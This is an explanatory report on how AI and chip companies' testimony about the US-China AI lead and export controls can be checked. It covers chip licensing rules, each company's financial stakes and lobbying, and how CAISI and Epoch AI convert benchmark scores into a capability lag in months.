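# What AI companies tell legislators about AI leads and export controls, and how to check it

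## What do AI companies testify about, and before whom?

Companies that develop AI or make the chips it runs on regularly testify before legislators and speak at international security meetings about the rivalry between the United States and China. They mostly address how far American AI is ahead of Chinese AI and how American restrictions on chip exports have affected that gap. These witnesses often know more about the subject than anyone else present, but they also have a financial stake in the answers. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, sells to Chinese customers when the law allows it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, competes with Chinese developers and has urged Congress to tighten the export controls.

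### Chips and models

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training a model means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until its outputs improve. Running the trained model, called inference, means passing each request through the numbers to produce an answer. Both require an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. An AI chip performs vast numbers of these calculations at once, which an ordinary processor cannot do. Only a few companies can make such chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). During inference, the chip has to keep fetching parameters from memory, so a chip with modest arithmetic speed and very fast memory can still be good at serving users.

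The case for restricting exports starts from this dependence. David Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank and a former National Security Council official, favors tighter controls. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), he granted that China has world-class engineers and enormous energy resources. He argued that computing power ("compute") would probably still decide the contest, because a developer with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems.

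A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run, so outsiders can test it without the developer's help. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025. A capability lag is the time between one group reaching a capability level and another matching it. If an American model first scores 80% on a test in January and a Chinese model does so in July, the lag on that test is six months. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Feith warned senators about covert distillation, in which a lab systematically queries a rival's model, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. A lab that distills can shorten its lag with fewer chips than it would otherwise need.

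### What the export controls restrict

Under US export controls, a company that wants to send a controlled AI chip to China applies for a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, which reviews the application under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS nearly always refuses. Some lawyers describe that policy as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under "case-by-case review", an applicant has a real chance of approval. The controls also apply to foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal amount of American content.

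BIS sorts chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Since 2022 the agency has moved the line several times:

- October 7, 2022: BIS issued its first broad controls on advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment, which it revised a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
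- October 2023: The revision caught further chips, among them Nvidia's H800. DeepSeek later trained the model underlying R1 on H800s that it had probably secured before the revision took effect. From November 17, 2023, the license requirement also followed Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.
- January and May 2025: The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
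- April and July 2025: The Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the American limits. It reversed itself three months later, as Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounted.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its more powerful H200, with 25% going to the US government.
- January 15, 2026: BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
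- May 31, 2026: BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement for overseas subsidiaries still applied, a point that the retreat from the Diffusion Rule had left unclear, according to the law-firm note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
- November 19, 2026: A new rule on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies took effect.

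The H20 shows why a limit on arithmetic speed alone is a crude control. Nvidia reduced the chip's arithmetic speed but kept its fast memory. In *Questions for the Record*, Anthropic co-founder and head of policy Jack Clark (2025) cited an estimate that the H20 runs trained models about 20% faster than the H100, which the rules did restrict.

"Allowed" is also imprecise for the H200, because its export is subject to conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delays. It may send China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test at least a sample from every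 shipment. Because the chips are made in Taiwan, testing also brings them into the United States, where the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff. The Congressional Research Service thought the legality of this was debatable, since a 2018 statute forbids fees in connection with export licenses and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

In rough outline, the rules of December 2026 keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips under a presumption of denial for China. H200-class chips get case-by-case review when the buyer is in China or Macau, but a presumption of denial when the buyer is a Chinese company's overseas arm. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now also needs a license for chips it knows will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million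 TPP of computing power. That is around 760 H200s, at about 15,800 TPP each. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. The same rule requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-headquartered buyers, and it repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from renting abroad the chips they may not import.

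On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of an annual defense bill that would further restrict China's access to AI chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

Export rules are a poor guide to what has shipped. Seven months after the H200 announcement, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been only "minimal exports" of the chip to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was also restricting imports. Limited deliveries arrived in August under Chinese import licenses, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia then told investors that in its third quarter it had sold China $2.4 billion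 of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. By mid-November it had stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). So when a witness credits or blames "export controls" for something, it helps to ask which rule and which month they mean, and whether any chips were shipping at the time.

### Lead claims and effect claims

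A lead claim is about how far one country or lab is ahead of another in AI capability. An effect claim is about what export controls have caused or would cause. Witnesses often conflate these claims, which need different evidence.

Clark's written answers to a House committee, dated September 10, 2025, contain both a lead claim and an effect claim. He wrote that DeepSeek's R1 had temporarily narrowed the American lead from 18 months to 6. He also wrote that reliance on chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, had reportedly delayed DeepSeek's next model, R2, "demonstrating the efficacy of existing export controls."

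Anyone with enough hardware can check much of the lead claim. R1 is an open-weight model, so a skeptic can download it, give it the same tests as a series of American models, and find the date when an American model first did as well. A second tester can repeat the measurement, though people will argue about which tests to use. Clark himself reported that R1 was competitive in mathematics but behind in reasoning and scientific knowledge, which suggests that a single number of months obscures differences between areas.

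The claim that export controls delayed DeepSeek's R2 depends on four conditions. First, R2 was late. Second, trouble with Huawei chips caused the delay, rather than one of the many other things that can hold up a model. Third, DeepSeek turned to Huawei because American rules kept better chips out of reach, not because the Chinese government wanted it to. Fourth, DeepSeek could have finished sooner with those better chips. An insider could confirm the first two. The third concerns motives, and the dates make it harder to establish, because the H20 was legal to export before April 2025 and again from July. The fourth is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without the controls, so an analyst can only estimate it by finding a comparison that approximates those conditions.

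Clark's two claims also have different sources, which is easy to miss because both appear in the same document under his name. His claim about the lead drew on first-hand knowledge, since Anthropic's own staff had tested R1. His claim about the delay to R2 relied on press reports. A frontier developer has expert knowledge of what models can do, but it may know little more than a newspaper reader about why a DeepSeek release was late.

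Feith, who wants tighter controls, acknowledged the same difficulty in explaining why no H200s had reached China as of April 2026. He conceded that American licensing rules might be the reason. But he also suggested that some in Beijing wanted to force Chinese labs to use Huawei chips, that others were holding out for Blackwells, or that China was already getting better chips by smuggling them, renting them or buying them abroad. Only the first of these explanations would mean that the controls were working as intended.

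Opponents of the controls also make claims about the controls' effects. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

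## What does each company stand to gain or lose?

Nvidia would sell more chips if legislators believed Huang's warning about Huawei, and Anthropic would face weaker Chinese rivals if legislators believed that the controls work. These interests don't make either claim false, and Huang may turn out to be right. Knowing them helps a listener separate what a company would say whether or not it was true from what it says against its own interest.

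Securities filings are the best public guide to the stakes, since a company that misleads investors in one can face lawsuits. But in the "risk factors" section, where a company lists what might go wrong, lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of, because investors sue over the ones left out. The section is therefore good evidence of what a company could lose, but not of how likely the loss is.

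### Chipmakers

China accounted for more than a quarter of Nvidia's revenue before the first broad controls. The yearly figures below come from Nvidia's annual reports and cover all its products, including those sold in Hong Kong. The last row covers only licensed Hopper chips and compares the sales figure in Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) with the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported.

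| Period | Rules at the time | Revenue from China | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022 | No broad controls | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| Year to January 2023 | First controls from October 2022 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| Year to January 2024 | H800 restricted from October 2023 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| Year to January 2025 | H20 legal without a license | $17.1 billion | 13% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | H200 licensed case by case | $2.4 billion | 2% |

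Nvidia's sales in China dipped at first under the controls, but they more than doubled between the first row and the fourth because Nvidia kept designing chips that stayed within the limits and Chinese demand kept rising. China's share of Nvidia's sales fell because sales elsewhere grew much faster.

In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring a license to export the H20 to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect. It then took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use, and reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20 orders. AMD, its main American rival, warned of a charge of up to $800 million on its own product for China. When the administration allowed sales again that summer, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China, but H20 sales came to only about $50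 million in the quarter to October 2025.

The government's cut rose to 25% for the H200. On $2.4 billion of sales, that would be about $600 million if the tariff applied to the full price. That revenue would give the administration a stake in the sales too, which is relevant when its officials defend them to Congress.

Nvidia gets only two percent of its revenue from China, but it hopes to sell more there. In May 2025 Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion, roughly a tenth of Nvidia's annual sales at its latest quarterly pace.

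One would expect a company in this position to argue that China is close behind and can make its own chips, so a ban achieves little. It would probably also say that the chips it wants to sell are not dangerous, and that few chips reach China illegally, because evidence of diversion could lead to tighter rules. And one would expect it to praise open-weight models from any country, because whoever downloads one needs chips to run it. Nvidia's interest in open-weight models is growing. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing them, according to a summary of its filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

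Huang's public argument mostly matches Nvidia's commercial interest. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Nvidia's conduct in November 2026 fits less well. It stopped shipping Hopper chips to China although it had American approval, and it forecast $130 billion of revenue for the next quarter, assuming no AI chip sales there. Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Huang's resignation the week before, gave no reason. The same day, the company announced a board committee on national security and export controls. Bloomberg reported that the committee's chair, Harvey Jones, acknowledged that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026)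 described the new management as markedly more cautious about China.

Nvidia may have sincerely changed its position, but it also had little to lose by halting the sales. Its Chinese sales were under heightened scrutiny in Washington at the time, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China*, and stopping them cost the company about 2% of its revenue.

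### Developers of closed models

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their leading models secret and sell access to them. Anthropic's accounts are public because it has filed a Form S-1, which a company must submit before first selling shares to the public. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which examined an amended version from early November, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier, and its operating loss was $567 million. Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, came to about $895 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment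 and can leave at any time.

Cheap Chinese open-weight models make it easier for business customers to leave. Chen (2026), in *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事，但中国大模型已把价格打到冰点*, an article for Tencent News, reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the weights about ten days later. Few businesses can afford the hardware to run it, so Moonshot negotiated with cloud companies for a share of the revenue, up to 30%. On September 18, Kimi K3 went on sale in Amazon's cloud, where many businesses already bought Claude.

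Prices were falling at the same time. Between March and October, the price businesses actually paid per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) fell from $1.15 to $0.68, and Anthropic priced its new Opus 5.5 model 20% below the previous one. Chen thought OpenAI was a bigger cause than the Chinese labs, because it had returned to the business market with GPT-6 at half its former price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also thought Anthropic had struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others. So the chip controls protect Anthropic from Chinese competition, which looks like a smaller problem for it than competition from OpenAI.

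Anthropic also competes with Chinese buyers for chips, and shortages raise its costs. One of the two main causes it gave for its third-quarter loss was $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, which cost far more than long-term ones. But Nvidia's licensed sales to China that quarter were only about 2% of its data center revenue, so keeping those chips in the United States would hardly have changed Anthropic's bill. The effect would be more noticeable if China were buying $50 billion of chips a year.

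Anthropic's S-1 also lists distillation as a risk. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarizes the risk factors that concern China. Anthropic tells investors that outsiders have tried to copy its models, which could help competitors launch cheaper products. It also warns that stricter AI regulation in Western countries could let developers elsewhere move faster.

Companies also stand to gain government contracts, because officials who believe they are in a race have more reason to buy AI. Anthropic has lost some of this business after refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). By June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows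 off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026).

These incentives should lead a closed-model developer to tell legislators that chip controls work and that China is close enough to make tightening them urgent. They should also lead it to attribute Chinese progress to distillation, which lets it argue that China is catching up even though the controls are working. With customers and investors, the same developer gains by stressing how far ahead it is. Any difference between what it says about its lead in a sales presentation and in a hearing is worth questioning.

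Anthropic's position on chips closely fits this expectation, as does its reaction to export controls on its own products. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended all customer access and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the restrictions, which the government later lifted. But a restriction on sales to anyone abroad is far broader than one on chip sales to China, and a company could support the chip controls and oppose the model restrictions on the merits.

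Some of Anthropic's choices have cost it money. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It also kept opposing chip sales to China after Nvidia, which profits from them, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In its S-1, Anthropic slightly weakens its own case by acknowledging that chip controls have affected how the world's supply is allocated and that further changes could affect the price of computing power. None of this is conclusive. Cutting off Chinese-owned customers makes distillation harder, which serves Anthropic's competitive interest as well as its stated principle, and lawyers typically add statements like the one about supply.

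OpenAI has most of the same interests as Anthropic, yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in August 2025 that his instinct was that export controls do not work. The two companies are in nearly the same business but took different positions, so a company's type only roughly predicts what it will say. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI relies more heavily on Nvidia, while Anthropic also runs its models on chips that Google and Amazon design.

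### Cloud companies, toolmakers and Chinese labs

Nvidia's "hyperscale" customers, mostly the largest cloud companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data center revenue last quarter. They would probably favor rules that give American buyers priority and dislike rules that limit who can rent their computing power.

Amazon has a financial interest in both Anthropic and a competing model. It recorded a $53 billion paper gain on its Anthropic stake in the second quarter of 2026, according to Chen, and Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. But Amazon also sells access to Kimi K3, which competes with Claude, so protecting its Anthropic stake is not its only concern.

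Makers of chip manufacturing equipment have relied on China even more than Nvidia did. In fiscal 2024, China accounted for 37% of revenue at Applied Materials and 42% at Lam Research, two of the largest American toolmakers. These companies have a reason to argue that American controls simply shift business to Dutch and Japanese competitors. American toolmakers have urged Washington to get allies to adopt matching rules. That would remove their disadvantage but also tighten the controls on China overall.

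A Chinese lab needs customers, investors and official favor at home, so it gains by looking strong and has reason to claim near-parity with American models and play down any shortage of chips. But in a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. His statement is hard to explain as salesmanship, because it made DeepSeek look constrained and supporters of the controls often quote it.

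### Why agreement that China is close behind proves little

The claim that China is close behind is useful to almost everyone in this debate. Nvidia can use it to argue that export controls have failed and that it should be free to sell chips to China. Anthropic can use it to argue that the American lead is fragile and that Congress should tighten the controls. Any American developer can argue against domestic regulation by saying it would let China overtake the United States, and Chinese labs can use the claim to win customers.

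Agreement between opponents is a good reason to trust a claim when at least one of them would have preferred to deny it. Here neither company has much reason to deny that China is close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each witness would say China is close 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. A listener who starts out thinking the claim is 50% likely should move to about 53% after hearing one witness and 56% after hearing both, even if the two formed their views separately. If a witness would make the claim only 20% of the time when it was false, hearing that one witness should move the listener to about 82%.

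Congress would learn much more if Nvidia told it that Chinese developers were far behind, or if Anthropic told it that the American lead was safe without tighter controls.

### Positions on the bills

Federal law requires companies to disclose each quarter how much they spent on lobbying in total and which bills they discussed, but not which side they took or how much they spent on each bill. Companies' positions on chip legislation have mostly come out through public statements and the press.

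The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. In October 2025, the Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill. Microsoft backed it publicly, Amazon's cloud division backed it in private conversations with Senate staff, and Anthropic also supported it. Nvidia and the White House opposed it. Nvidia argued that it never deprives American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill therefore addressed a problem that did not exist.

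Congress left the measure out of the final law that December. Companies that buy chips had supported it and the company that sells them had opposed it, much as their interests would suggest. Google and Meta took no public position, although the bill would have given them priority for chips too. Part of the idea survived in the January 2026 rule on the H200, which requires a certification about American customers.

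The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to include location verification and exporters to report suspected diversion. Nvidia has argued that hackers could exploit compulsory controls built into chips. It later developed location software that customers can choose to install, so it seems to object more to the mandate and the method than to the idea of locating chips.

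A third bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, over the objections of David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI. Most recently, lawmakers have again tried to pass chip restrictions through the annual defense bill. The House had yet to vote on the text released on December 8, 2026.

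### Paid advocacy

Some of the money goes to persuading the public. In an Instagram video posted on April 1, 2026, the lifestyle influencer Melissa Strahle told her 1.4 million followers that the country needed to invest in "American-made AI". She labeled the video an advertisement but didn't name the client. In a WIRED report that May, *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, Taylor Lorenz identified the client as Build American AI, a group that does not have to disclose its donors. The group is tied to Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). Tech figures affiliated with companies such as OpenAI and Palantir support the super PAC, and some fund it directly.

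The campaign reportedly encouraged influencers to talk about what Chinese progress could mean for American jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that when Build American AI launched, its main cause was a single federal approach to AI regulation in place of state laws. Chip exports do not seem to have been the campaign's focus. It used the claim that China is close behind for domestic purposes, through influencers whose followers could not see who was paying.

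The evidence connects the campaign to people with ties to these companies, but it does not show that OpenAI or Palantir ordered or paid for the videos. A legislator who suspects they did would have to ask them.

Anthropic also spends on politics. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that favors AI safeguards and chip export controls. Because the donation is public, anyone who hears from the group can take the donor into account.

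### The companies' reply

The companies answer that they are acting for the country or for safety. Huang presents sales to China as a way to keep the world using American technology. Anthropic can point to its status as a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states and commits to working with free societies to prevent that.

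These motives may well be sincere. But Anthropic's duty to balance interests gives its directors wide discretion, and neither company's stated motive conflicts with its commercial interest on chips. Sincere executives can also be wrong, particularly about a policy that benefits their company financially, because they have little reason to look for evidence against it.

The reply carries more weight where a company gave something up for its stated reason. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the clearest case. The company lost government business as a result and has told investors it could lose other customers too. This is decent evidence that Anthropic will lose money over a principle, but the dispute had nothing to do with Chinese AI, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic measures the American lead correctly.

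## How is a capability gap turned into a number of months?

Checking a company's claim about an AI lead requires a measurement that the company did not make. Two organizations that sell neither chips nor models publish such measurements: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within the standards agency NIST, and Epoch AI, a research group. Both convert test results into a capability lag in months, and the rules they choose for this conversion can change the lag by several months even when the test results stay the same.

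### Why one test is not enough

A benchmark is a set of tasks with checkable answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. The simplest measure of a lag is the difference in age between two models with about the same score on one benchmark. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies this measure to hacking skills. On a set of short tasks, DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched a Claude model five months older, but on a simulated network attack it did worse than a Claude model seven months older.

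So the lag depends on the test, and each test can only distinguish models within a limited range of ability. When CAISI (2026) gave models a set of math competition problems, V4 Pro solved 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved them all. These scores don't show how much better GPT-5.5 is at math, because it reached the maximum. On very hard tests, all but the newest models score near zero. Epoch AI finds that the best models tend to approach a benchmark's top score within one to three years. A tester who wants to place a 2026 model on a timeline that starts in 2023 will therefore struggle to find one benchmark that was informative throughout.

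Small tests are also noisy. That math set has 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points. UK AISI and CAISI had to rate the overall hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, from one benchmark of 41 tasks, and their estimate was less certain than for any other model in the comparison (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

### Scoring models and tasks together

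Both CAISI and Epoch AI get around these problems with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. It comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. CAISI uses the simplest version, which has one formula:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a particular model solves a particular task. θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A model solves the task 50% of the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its capability is one unit higher, and 88% of the time when it is two units higher.

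The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds equal e^(θ − δ), so a fixed increase in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. This strong assumption about how models differ makes it possible to give each model a single score.

Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so the tester estimates them from a grid with a row for each model, a column for each task, and a mark for each success or failure. A computer adjusts all the capabilities and difficulties until the formula fits the grid as closely as possible. A task that only strong models solve ends up with a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks ends up with a high capability. The computer can estimate both at once, even though each depends on the other, because the grid holds far more results than there are unknowns.

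The grid can have blanks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A has taken only test X and solved half of it, model B has taken only test Y and solved half of Y, and model C has taken both and solved 88% of X and 50% of Y. Assume that all the tasks within a test are equally hard. By the formula, C's scores make Y two units harder than X. Since A and B each solved half of their own test, B is two units more capable than A and should solve about 88% of X, which it hasn't taken.

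Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Each tester therefore picks a convenient scale. On CAISI's scale, scoring 200 points higher roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes this scale as a tenfold increase in the odds per 400 points, the same as in chess ratings.

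### A worked case: DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro as an open-weight model on April 24, 2026, and CAISI published its evaluation a week later. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held out, meaning their questions are not public, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. CAISI built one of these, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other was a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2's abstract reasoning puzzles, which a few outside parties may have seen.

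| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Math | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
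| Math | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Math | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All | IRT score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones with inconvenient results. It ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result. V4 Pro's 32% on the hacking benchmark is an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

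CAISI also limited how much work each model could do. On tasks that take many steps, a higher limit gives a model more chances to correct mistakes, so a tester could raise the model's score just by raising the limit. CAISI allowed one million "weighted tokens" on PortBench and the hacking challenges, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. Tokens the model writes count in full toward the limit, while tokens it reads count for much less.

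Each domain received a fifth of the weight, split equally among its benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2, the only benchmark in its domain, therefore counted as much as the three math contests together. If only the nine benchmarks in the table are counted, the three on which V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 percentage points carried half the total weight. The full calculation used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, including older benchmarks so that it could place earlier models on the same scale. Weighting the domains equally is reasonable, but a tester who gave most of the weight to science and math would have found a smaller gap.

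GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200. Each step triples the odds of success, so 2.3 steps multiply them by about 12.5. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 12.5 to 1. GPT-5.5 therefore succeeds in 12.5 out of 13.5 attempts, or about 93%. If the odds instead grow tenfold every 400 points, the factor is 14 and the success rate still rounds to 93%.

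The benchmark percentages imply smaller differences. On ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro's 46% corresponds to odds of 0.85 and GPT-5.5's 79% to odds of 3.8, a factor of only 4.4. At least part of the reason is that a benchmark score averages over tasks of varying difficulty. Suppose V4 Pro solves half of a benchmark's tasks 50% of the time, and neither model can solve the rest. If GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 times higher on the solvable tasks, V4 Pro scores 25% overall and GPT-5.5 scores 46%, and the factor calculated from those totals is only 2.6. Real tasks also don't follow the formula exactly. The 12.5 describes a single task under the formula's assumptions, so it won't necessarily match the factor calculated from any row of the table.

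### Finding the matching date

A score of 800 means little to a legislator, so CAISI converted it into time by looking for an earlier American model that performed about as well. It found GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, about eight and a half months before V4 Pro came out, and reported a lag of "about 8 months". If CAISI had used the scores DeepSeek published, it would have matched V4 Pro with models about two months old.

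A single match can depend on when the models happened to be released, so CAISI also fits a straight line to the capability of each country's frontier models over time. It counts a model as frontier here if it is more capable than every earlier model from the same country. The American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that combines many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explained the approach. They wanted to include as many benchmarks as possible, but for many of them only the overall score is available, without the result on each question. So they applied the idea behind IRT to whole benchmarks:

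score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The new term, α (alpha), is the benchmark's slope, which reflects how varied its tasks are. If the tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. If they range from easy to very hard, the score climbs slowly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty. A model has to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 to do so on WeirdML.

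Ho and colleagues had 1,324 of a possible 6,802 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the grid was blank. Models tested on several benchmarks linked the rest, as model C did above. The team chose capabilities, difficulties and slopes that kept the squared differences between predicted and actual scores small. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian method, which gives each model a range of plausible scores. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the ECI scale, so ECI points and CAISI points are different units.

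Ho and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of working with whole benchmarks: splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, although the questions would be the same. A single score also doesn't show a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

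Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, paid for the paper, and two DeepMind researchers co-wrote it. Epoch AI's *Overview* states that the index is an independent product and that Epoch has full rights to it. The code is public, so readers can rerun it with different benchmarks.

Epoch AI's index supports CAISI's match between V4 Pro and GPT-5. In a summer 2026 version, V4 Pro scored 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150. The two testers use some of the same benchmarks, so this is not fully independent confirmation, but they combine the results differently.

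### When points and months tell different stories

On a chart with dates along the bottom and capability up the side, the vertical gap is the difference in points between the leader and the follower on a given day. The horizontal gap is the capability lag, measured in months. For V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, the vertical gap was 460 points and the horizontal gap was about eight months.

When progress speeds up, the gap in points can grow while the gap in months stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterward. A follower that always reached each level seven months after the leader would be 4.7 points behind at the old pace and 8.75 points behind once both were improving at the new pace. A witness could then truthfully tell Congress either that the American lead had nearly doubled, measured in points,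 or that it had not changed, measured in months.

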